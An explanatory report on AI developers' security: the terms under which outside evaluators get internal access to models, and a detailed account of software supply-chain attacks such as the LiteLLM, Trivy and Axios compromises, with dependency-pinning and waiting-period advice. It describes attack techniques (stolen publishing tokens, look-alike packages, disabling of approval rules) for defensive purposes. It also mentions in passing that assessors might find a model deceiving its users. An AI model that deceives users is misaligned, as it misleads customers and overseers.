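The terms differ a good deal. The first column below draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The second draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the excerpts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

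| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
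| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce has less time than Apollo. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, which Transluce calls "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about those models. It will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

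Critics say that OpenAI has broken a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to provide "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She said that talking to employees matters because they point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

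OpenAI's terms for model testers are looser than those in the contract excerpts it published in 2025. Those required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

Developers have a security reason to be cautious with evaluators, because attackers target evaluators too. In an August account of two incidents, METR (2026) describes a campaign in May by attackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public website could have let outsiders read some data from private models, because METR had accidentally put that data in the wrong database. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

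Working on the developer's premises removes much of this danger. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's laptops, and Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices, so models and transcripts can stay on machines the developer controls. An evaluator with deep access on site may therefore be a smaller security risk than one that stores a few keys on its own servers.

Limits on conversation are harder to defend on these grounds because other safeguards exist. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Assessors can still remember secrets they hear, and evaluators such as METR also work with rival developers. Pre-approval therefore adds some secrecy, but it also lets OpenAI influence whom its assessors hear from.

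Deep access also gives evaluators more information that they can't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the gaps, but readers can check only part of its reasoning.

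Delaying publication raises a similar difficulty. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication. This is normal and sensible for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers. But if assessors find that a model deceives its users, customers may want to know before the fix is ready.

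Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees has a reason to accept that developer's redactions. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to the same document.

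### Controls for vendors on the inside

A developer that has to give a vendor access can still control where the vendor works. For data labelling, it can host the workspace itself, so that workers see instructions and examples in a browser but can't download them in bulk. If all of Mercor's clients had done this, intruders on Mercor's servers would have found less, though they could still have read what staff wrote about the projects on Slack. Dangerous tests should run on a separate network that blocks all outside connections except approved ones, as eSecurity Planet recommends.

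Inside that space, each permission should cover one person and one model. METR (2026) described its version of this in February. Only the researchers evaluating a private model can send it questions or see its answers. Staff sign in with hardware security keys, and most services accept only approved devices. METR gives each private model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even among people who know which model it means. Codenames reduce what a stray message or an overheard conversation reveals, though they don't stop hackers. A nightly search for "playful-panda" in a database of public results could also help find misplaced files, since it should return nothing.

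A month later, an attacker took an API key from a METR researcher's personal cloud server, which was outside METR's managed systems and had been left open to the internet by a bug. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. The rules about devices had failed, but the separation between sensitive and ordinary work held. The researcher had no access to private models, so the key opened only public ones.

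The theft lasted so long partly because METR's normal work also looks unusual, since large evaluations use huge amounts of computing and produce many strange errors. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can. Developers that issue keys to testers should offer spending limits by default and monitor usage themselves. They can compare usage with the agreed test schedule, and should call the tester if a key is heavily used in a week with no planned test.

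Splitting the data among suppliers limits what any one of them can lose. Suppose a developer divides its labelling equally among four firms, each with a 1% chance of a break-in per year. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 1% to about 3.9%, but each break-in exposes only a quarter of the data. The average loss stays the same, and losing everything at once becomes very unlikely as long as the firms don't share a weakness such as LiteLLM.

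This arithmetic applies to the data but not necessarily to the grading method. If all four firms receive the same instructions, a break-in at any of them reveals the instructions in full, so using four firms nearly quadruples the risk that they leak. The developer should instead split the work by subject, so that one firm gets the medical questions and instructions and another gets the legal ones. It then has to check that the four firms' graders apply similar standards, which a single supplier would have done itself.

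## How malicious code reaches a developer through a software package

Attackers broke into Mercor by tampering with LiteLLM, a free package that Mercor used. Mercor's own systems downloaded the altered package, so the attackers did not need to fool anyone who worked there. An AI developer runs the same risk with each of the thousands of packages it installs. Attackers can get malicious code into a real package or get a developer's tools to fetch a fake one.

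### Taking over a real package

The most direct method is to take over the account of a maintainer, someone allowed to publish new versions. An attacker might lure the maintainer to a fake sign-in page, collect the password and release a malicious version under the package's real name. The best way to stop this is to secure the login. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication for everyone who publishes there, and its *Incident Report* (2026) on that spring's attacks recommends hardware keys.

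A second factor doesn't protect a build pipeline, because no one is there to tap a security key. Many projects instead store a token in the pipeline that lets it publish packages without anyone logging in. A thief who copies the token can use it months later from any computer.

Attackers can copy it by compromising a tool that runs inside the pipeline or by proposing a change to a public project. Some pipelines automatically run jobs on proposals from strangers, and a badly written job may run a proposal's title as a command.

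Maintainers can remove such jobs and can also stop storing the token. With PyPI's trusted publishing, the pipeline proves to PyPI which project it belongs to and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can still publish, because PyPI issues the credential to the pipeline regardless of what code it is running.

### Getting a fake package installed

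Other attackers register a new package with a name close to that of a popular one and wait for someone to mistype the popular name. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, many of them look-alikes. PyPI gains about 700 to 800 new projects every day and relies on outside researchers to scan them. By letting its tools install only packages from an approved list, a developer can protect itself better than PyPI can.

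A look-alike package only reaches developers who install it by mistake, which limits the damage. A tampered version of a real package also reaches developers who chose the right one, as OpenAI found with Axios and TanStack.

Attackers can also give a malicious public package the same name as a private one, so that installation tools fetch the wrong package. The makers of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, kept a package named torchtriton in their own store for people who used PyTorch's daily test builds. In December 2022, somebody published another package under that name on PyPI, and the installation tool, which looked in both places, took the public one. Linux users who installed a test build with that tool between 25 and 30 December got malware that collected files from their machines, including keys for logging in to other computers.

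PyTorch's maintainers renamed their package and reserved the new name on PyPI. Any company with private packages can reserve their names too. It can also set its tools to fetch those packages only from its own store, which is safer because no one has to remember to reserve each new name.

### When the code runs

A malicious file does nothing until something runs it. Some packages run a script during installation, and developers can block many of these scripts in their tools' settings. In other cases the code runs only when a program loads the package, so installing it does not run the code.

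Attackers can also exploit Python's startup process. Each time Python starts, it reads certain small files in the folder where packages are installed and executes some of the lines in them. A package that adds one of these files can run code whenever any Python program starts on that computer.

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 used two of these methods. According to Penligent's *LiteLLM on PyPI Was Compromised*, version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded part of LiteLLM, and version 1.82.8 added a startup file. Blocking installation scripts would not have stopped either version, although PyPI describes the malware more loosely as running on installation.

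Once the code is running, the developer can only limit what it steals. Keeping production credentials off a laptop leaves fewer credentials for the code to find, and restricting a pipeline's network access to a short list of approved addresses makes it harder for the code to send stolen ones out.

### How an attack spreads itself

Attackers often look for credentials that let them publish more packages. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects credentials from developers' machines, the attackers use them to tamper with other packages, and those packages collect more credentials from new victims' machines.

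If each malicious release captures usable publishing credentials for two other packages on average, the number of newly compromised packages would double each round. Starting from one package, the tenth round alone would add more than a thousand. The attack dies out if maintainers and registries act fast enough to bring the average below one. Credentials that expire within minutes help a great deal, because most are useless by the time the attacker tries them.

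In September 2025 a worm nicknamed Shai-Hulud spread automatically through npm. It searched each infected machine for npm credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack they named "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to LiteLLM, it put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the package that the French developer Mistral provides for connecting to its models. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral, but the attack did not affect it because it sends its requests directly and had never installed Mistral's package.

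### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

A group known as TeamPCP started the best-documented chain on 19 March 2026 with Trivy, Aqua Security's free security scanner. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group published a malicious Trivy release through an automated Aqua account and tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on a ready-made step that many pipelines use to run Trivy. A project's owner can move a label from one piece of code to another, so a pipeline that requested an old, trusted version by its label could still receive the malicious code. Requesting the step by its content hash would have kept the pipeline safe, because a hash identifies the code itself.

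LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, and three weaknesses let the attackers get from the scanner to the package, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer:

- The pipeline did not fix Trivy to a known version, so it fetched the malicious one.
- All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read what was meant for the publishing step.
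- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two stores of ready-made container images.

A security scanner has no need of publishing credentials. Correcting any one of the three would probably have broken the chain.

The attackers published version 1.82.7 on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* repeats a report that the attackers hijacked the maintainers' accounts, whereas Dholakia and Jaff trace the release to the stolen credentials. If Dholakia and Jaff are right, two-factor authentication on the maintainers' accounts would not have prevented the release.

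LiteLLM's engineers found no malicious code in the main version of the source on GitHub. The attackers had uploaded a different file to PyPI, so anyone who reviewed the public source before installing the package would have seen nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that the malware might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if it had worked properly. People looked for the cause after a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed.

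### How long, and how many

Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, and news reports have repeated that figure. PyPI puts the total exposure at two hours and 32 minutes. The first user report came an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and staff quarantined the package an hour and 12 minutes later.

PyPI's figure is more believable, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine and partly because 40 minutes seems too short to explain the download counts. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation fetched a malicious version. Trend Micro reports a higher rate of about 3.4 million downloads a day, but that would still give only about 95,000 in 40 minutes.

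The 119,000 downloads over two and a half hours averaged nearly 800 a minute, just under half the normal rate. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations requested the newest version. The rest specified an older version and did not receive the malicious code.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were also unaffected. A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built its image from a list of exact package versions, which did not include the two malicious releases.

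The number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims, because one pipeline may install a package dozens of times a day and security companies download packages to inspect them. For several months nobody could say who had lost what. In August the security company CloudSEK used stolen data that the attackers had left in public to estimate that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines (paddo, 2026, *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*).

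SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce among the organisations potentially affected. It also reports CloudSEK's warning that the figures are "reconstructed exposure" and need independent verification.

The pipeline figure calls for particular caution because it is more than three times PyPI's download count. Some of the gap could be due to companies downloading a package once and sharing the copy among many pipelines. The stolen data may also include credentials that the attackers took through Trivy or other tools. In either case, 2,500 is better read as the number of organisations with reason to check for a break-in than as the number of confirmed break-ins.

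Deleting a malicious version was not enough for those that had installed it. Datadog Security Labs advised them to assume that the attackers had every credential on the machine and to look for anything left behind. On 27 March the same attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, which stayed up for three hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. The first report arrived after an hour and 45 minutes, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine nearly two hours later.

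### October 2026: LiteLLM's own pipeline

The next attack on LiteLLM began on 27 May, when somebody at the company mistakenly published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). Colleagues noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But they never revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied the file could still use the key.

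On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system held a GitHub token because its agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories. A token with permission to propose changes in a few repositories would have been enough, but LiteLLM had supplied one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers. The token also let the attacker skip the extra identity check that GitHub requires for sensitive actions, because GitHub treats this type of token as having already passed the check.

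The attacker then set up short-lived jobs in LiteLLM's pipelines to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these jobs minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Nobody at LiteLLM stopped the intrusion for the next eleven days.

LiteLLM kept its release process in a separate repository with strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker first tried to get a change approved there and failed, then used the owner's token on 21 October to switch the rules off. The attacker's change set the pipeline to take LiteLLM's code from a repository belonging to "Berri-AI" rather than the genuine "BerriAI", a difference that a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

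As a further safeguard, LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve any release an engineer started. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to release a version together. The attacker had tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces.

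The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and malicious Docker images followed within minutes. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California), and PyPI had quarantined the package by 13:23. The Docker images stayed online for another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

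This time the attacker replaced the official Docker images behind general labels such as "latest" with malicious ones, so people who had escaped in March by using the official image could now receive malware through it. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

Like the malware in version 1.82.8, this malware ran whenever a Python program started. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, pipeline secrets and tokens for AI coding tools. It also took the keys that LiteLLM stores. Many companies run LiteLLM as a single gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, so one installation may hold the keys to all of them. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the package also installed a back door,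 so changing the stolen passwords without cleaning the machine would not have been enough.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours, which is less time than many companies need to read a warning, find the affected machines and replace the keys. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release, but organisations have little reason to disclose one, and the scale of the March incident took months to emerge.

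### Why the March repairs did not hold

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases, hired Google's investigators at Mandiant, deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code and announced a rebuilt pipeline within a week. These repairs addressed the weaknesses the March attackers had used, but the October attacker did not need those weaknesses.

| Weakness in March | Repair planned or made | Why it did not help in October |
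|---|---|---|
| All steps of the pipeline shared one environment | Separate environments for tests, scans and publishing | The attacker had an owner's control over the repositories that define every step |
| The pipeline stored long-lived publishing credentials | Trusted publishing, with credentials that soon expire | The hijacked pipeline could obtain valid credentials itself |
| The pipeline fetched the newest Trivy | Exact versions of outside tools | The attack did not come through an outside tool |
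| Users could not tell whether a release came from LiteLLM | Signed releases | LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious one |

The repairs still had some value, because the attacker had to override the strict approval rules openly. According to The Hacker News, the attacker began to alter the release process at 10:08 UTC, an hour and a half before publication. An alert that woke somebody when the rules changed might have prevented the release. An email would probably have gone unread, because it was three in the morning in California.

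Revoking the master key in May would have been much easier. Jensen and Wang call the incident "a strong illustration of the risks" of failing to replace a key that may have leaked. A company can avoid this by treating a leak as unresolved until someone has tried the old key, which takes a minute, and seen it fail.

The agent system also shows how a new tool can undermine existing safeguards. LiteLLM described the system as experimental but gave it more power over releases than any single engineer had under the normal rules. An inventory of programs that hold an owner's token, or a rule that no program may hold one, would have exposed this.

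LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases and introduced a private registry for urgent security fixes. The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, has also reviewed LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM said in late November that the first fixes would follow within days. The review should make LiteLLM safer to run, but it would not have prevented either attack, because neither depended on a flaw in LiteLLM's own code.

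### Who attacks, and why

Most of the known attackers seem to want money. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, but that attacker's tests of stolen Amazon accounts fit a financial motive. The attacker inside LiteLLM's own systems also looked mainly for keys to AI services.

Thieves may also pass stolen access to others. TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM, but a different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. Nobody has established how Lapsus$ got the data, if it did. An AI developer that loses a key to an ordinary thief therefore can't assume that only ordinary thieves will use it. A rival or a foreign government might pay more for the developer's source code than a criminal could earn by running chatbots on the developer's account.

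Governments also attack packages directly. Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Security companies call the group Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on BlueNoroff in 2019 and said that the North Korean government had formed it to earn money illegally. Amazon's attribution can't explain every attack in the surge, since investigators link the Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises to TeamPCP.

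Amazon also warns that the North Korean group is using generative AI to help disguise malware inside trusted packages. The March malware was discovered because it crashed computers, and attackers who can use a model to check their code are less likely to make that kind of mistake.

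## When to install an update: pinning, waiting periods and urgent fixes

Most people who received the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had not chosen those versions. Their tools fetched the newest release, which was malware for two and a half hours. A developer can prevent this fairly easily by choosing when new code reaches its machines. It can pin each dependency, which means fixing it to a version already in use, and it can refuse any release that has been public for less than a set time. However, both rules also delay fixes for security holes.

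### How a tool picks a version

A JavaScript project lists its packages in a file, with a version or a range of versions beside each name. Version numbers usually have three parts. By convention, maintainers raise the first when a release may break programs that use the package, the second when they add features and the third when they fix faults. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) explains how two symbols turn a version into a range. For Axios they would work like this:

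| Entry | What the tool may install | Accepts the malicious 1.14.1? |
|---|---|---|
| `^1.14.0` | 1.14.0 or any later release that starts with 1 | Yes |
| `~1.14.0` | 1.14.0 or any later release that starts with 1.14 | Yes |
| `1.14.0` | Only that release | No |

A range saves engineers from editing the file for every small fix, but it also approves code that nobody has written yet.

Pinning the packages in this file is not enough, because each has dependencies with their own version ranges. According to The Hacker News, the security company GitGuardian found 1,750 Python packages whose settings would have automatically pulled in the poisoned versions from the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks.

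A lock file deals with this by recording the exact versions of transitive packages as well as direct ones. It should also record each file's content hash, so that the install tool rejects a swapped file. PyPI warns that the common `pip freeze` command saves only names and versions, so its output is not a real lock file. The build pipeline must also install strictly from the lock file, since some install commands will otherwise update it.

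Pipelines need the same care with the ready-made steps they borrow from other projects. The attackers in the Trivy attack abused floating tags, which are version labels that can be moved to different code. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) records that attackers also rewrote the tags of another widely used step, codfish/semantic-release-action, on 24 June. A pipeline avoids this by requesting a step by its commit hash instead of a tag, but the hash doesn't cover any packages the step downloads while it runs.

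Larger companies can also run an internal mirror, their own copy of the parts of a registry they use. Laptops and pipelines download from the mirror, and the company decides which releases enter it. This control includes packages that engineers install outside any project, where no lock file applies. It works only if the company also blocks direct downloads from the public registry.

### Waiting periods

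Someone eventually has to update the pins, and many teams leave that to a bot that proposes each new release as soon as it appears. Datadog found in February 2026 that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. A waiting period makes the tool ignore a release until it has been public for long enough. In pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, this takes one line, and a second line lists any exemptions:

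```
# pnpm-workspace.yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 4320         # three days, in minutes
minimumReleaseAgeExclude: []    # empty except in an emergency
```

Waiting periods predate the current attacks. The update bot Renovate introduced a delay in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break programs that use it. In 2025, security became the main reason to wait. pnpm and Yarn added the setting that September, and five other tools, including npm and Python's pip and uv, added or extended theirs by the following April (Willison, 2026). GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026, except for security fixes.

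The waiting period is easy to set incorrectly. The number 7 means seven days in npm's settings but seven minutes in pnpm's. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular project that had no delay because its Dependabot settings contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. Current versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that pnpm will install a newer release anyway if no older one fits the requested range. The wait becomes strict only when the developer sets it explicitly, so a company should do so even if it agrees with the default.

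Few projects had chosen to delay updates before a waiting period became the default. Tanaka and colleagues identified 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects with a working Dependabot configuration, over the ten months to April 2026. Most of the delays they kept were seven days long. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only known motive, the project had added the delay after a warning from an automated checking tool, which suggests that many teams will wait if prompted.

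### Axios and the signing job

The Axios attack began about two weeks before the malicious release. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces an account by Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a Slack workspace with company branding and fake staff profiles. They then held a video meeting, during which Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" was malware that gave the attackers control of his computer and, through it, his npm account.

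The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. People began to report it at about 01:00, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project contacted npm directly, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

OpenAI's job for signing Mac applications ran during those three hours. OpenAI blames the job's configuration, which used a floating tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum release age for new packages. A waiting period of even four hours would have helped. The post doesn't explain how the tag led to Axios, but if the tag pointed to a step that fetched the newest Axios each time, a commit hash alone would not have helped, because the pinned step would still have fetched it.

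A signing job that downloads nothing would be safer still. One job can fetch packages and build the application, and a separate job can sign the finished file. Malware in a package could still tamper with the application during the build, but it could not reach the certificate.

OpenAI thought the attackers had probably failed to get the certificate, but it acted as if they had succeeded. If Apple had revoked the certificate at once, macOS might have blocked new downloads and first launches of every application signed with it, including the genuine ones. OpenAI therefore first signed new versions with a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop any further notarization under the old one. A fake ChatGPT application signed with the old certificate would then lack Apple's approval, and a Mac would refuse to open it unless the user overrode the warning.

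This allowed OpenAI to delay fully revoking the old certificate. It announced the problem on 10 April and set the full revocation for 8 May, promising to bring the date forward if it saw any misuse. It also checked every past notarization under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

Mac users had to update ChatGPT, Codex, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser, inside the application or from OpenAI's website. After 8 May, older versions would get no more updates and might stop working. Users didn't have to change their passwords, and other platforms were unaffected. OpenAI also told users to ignore installers that arrived by email, message or advertisement. This was sensible because fraudsters could use the announcement to make fake installers believable.

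The delay seems justified. Immediate revocation would have locked some customers out of genuine software, and only users who ignored a warning from their own computer were still at risk.

### TanStack, six weeks later

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in waiting periods for its package tools, better protection for the credentials in its pipelines, and software that checks where new packages come from. On 11 May, three days after the Axios cut-off, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack packages. OpenAI acknowledges that two employees' devices that had not yet received the new settings downloaded one.

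The malware used the two employees' access to enter some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". Those repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's iOS, Mac, Windows and Android applications. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the stolen material. It isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

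OpenAI then replaced the certificates on every platform. Only Mac users had to act, but many of them had just updated because of Axios. Users of ChatGPT version 1.2026.118, for example, had met the May deadline but needed to update again by 12 June. OpenAI again delayed revoking the old certificates for the same reason, and new notarizations under them were blocked in the meantime.

Companies normally roll out settings in phases, since a bad one can stop the whole company from building software. But a waiting period is a small change, and OpenAI could have started with the people whose laptops had access to repositories containing signing certificates. To do that, it would have needed an up-to-date list of which devices had the setting.

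The certificates were also stored in the wrong place. A company can keep its signing keys in a separate service or a hardware device that signs files on request and never releases the keys. An intruder with an engineer's access might still get one malicious file signed, but the request would leave a record, and the company would not have to replace a copied key.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer applies the same delay, d, to every update. Its expected yearly loss is roughly

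loss(d) = M × m(d) + F × f(d)

M is the annual loss malicious releases would cause if the developer installed every update immediately, and m(d) is the share of those releases still undetected after a delay of d. F is the loss security flaws would cause if attackers always exploited them before the developer installed the fix, and f(d) is the share of flaws that attackers exploit within d. A longer delay reduces m and increases f.

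Recent attacks suggest that m falls very quickly:

| Malicious release | Time online |
|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes (40 minutes according to LiteLLM) |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | About 1 hour 45 minutes |

Attackers usually take longer to exploit a flaw. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway put whatever a visitor sent as a key straight into a database command before checking that the key was real. A stranger could use this flaw to read the keys the gateway stored. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours and 7 minutes after the warning entered GitHub's public database of security advisories. The attacker went directly to the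 three tables with the most valuable secrets. Sysdig saw no sign that the attempt led to the use of a stolen key.

Given these times, a developer who waited one day before installing each update would have avoided every malicious release in the table and still had the LiteLLM fix before the first known attack. But one flaw is weak evidence for a general rule, and Clark mentions that attackers exploited a flaw in another tool, marimo, more quickly.

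The evidence about malicious releases is better. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 of them from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36, and a seven-day wait 40. Since none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days, three days would have worked as well as seven. An earlier count by the engineer William Woodruff, cited in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), was less favourable, with eight of ten attacks lasting under a week.

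This example combines the two kinds of loss, with M and F both set to $1 million and m taken from Santos-Grueiro's figures. The values of f are invented and assume that attackers exploit 2% of flaws within one day, 20% within three days and 40% within seven.

| Delay | Malicious releases | Unfixed flaws | Total | Total if security fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
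| 1 day | $122,000 | $20,000 | $142,000 | $122,000 |
| 3 days | $24,000 | $200,000 | $224,000 | $24,000 |
| 7 days | $24,000 | $400,000 | $424,000 | $24,000 |

With these values, one day is the best delay for a developer that must use the same delay for every update. If it can install security fixes immediately, three days is better, and waiting longer gains nothing. Other values for M, F and f would change the amounts. But m falls so steeply at first that some delay is worthwhile unless flaws do far more harm than malicious releases or attackers exploit the flaws within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives much the same reason for its three-day default, based on a review of 21 incidents.

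In the model, the waiting period and the attackers' work start at the same time. In practice, the waiting period starts when the fixed version comes out, but attackers often start when they read the warning. LiteLLM published its warning on its own project page on 20 April, almost four days before GitHub's database added it. If the fixed version came out with that first warning, a three-day wait would have ended before most users' tools alerted them, and a seven-day wait would have ended on the evening of 27 April, nearly two days after the attack began.

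The model also underrepresents attacks that go undetected for a long time. The 41 releases come from well-documented attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch. In a wider set of 4,229 malicious npm versions, Santos-Grueiro found that 24% had no public advisory within a day and 17% still had none after a week. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because an advisory often appears after npm has removed the package. Still, *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole Amazon credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical waiting period.

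Nobody seems to have compared break-in rates at companies that delay updates and companies that don't. Existing studies show what a delay would have blocked if attackers had behaved the same way. Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt by making their malware do nothing until the usual waiting period has passed.

### A fast lane for security fixes

The sensible policy is therefore to delay routine updates by about three days and handle security fixes separately. Dependabot and Renovate both skip the delay for security updates by default.

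The package tool on the engineer's machine may block a fix that the bot has proposed, because a setting like pnpm's checks only the age of a release. Routine updates can be blocked too. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because a package was updated almost every day and its new release was younger than pnpm's limit. Engineers who see this often may turn off the waiting period, so the bot's delay should be at least as long as the package tool's.

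In a real emergency, the developer can temporarily exempt a package from the waiting period. codenote.pages.dev's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes how a team responded to a serious flaw in React, a popular package for building web pages. The team added exemptions to its pnpm settings, upgraded, and then removed them. The last step is easy to forget, and a forgotten exemption permanently removes the waiting period for that package.

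An exemption should cover one exact version where the tool allows it. Santos-Grueiro describes a case where another pnpm check, based on how a release was published, blocked Axios 0.30.3, a genuine release. Exempting all of Axios in response would also have let in 0.30.4, which came from the attackers. With pip, an engineer can name the version in a single command and set the wait to zero for that command only, so no exemption remains afterwards.

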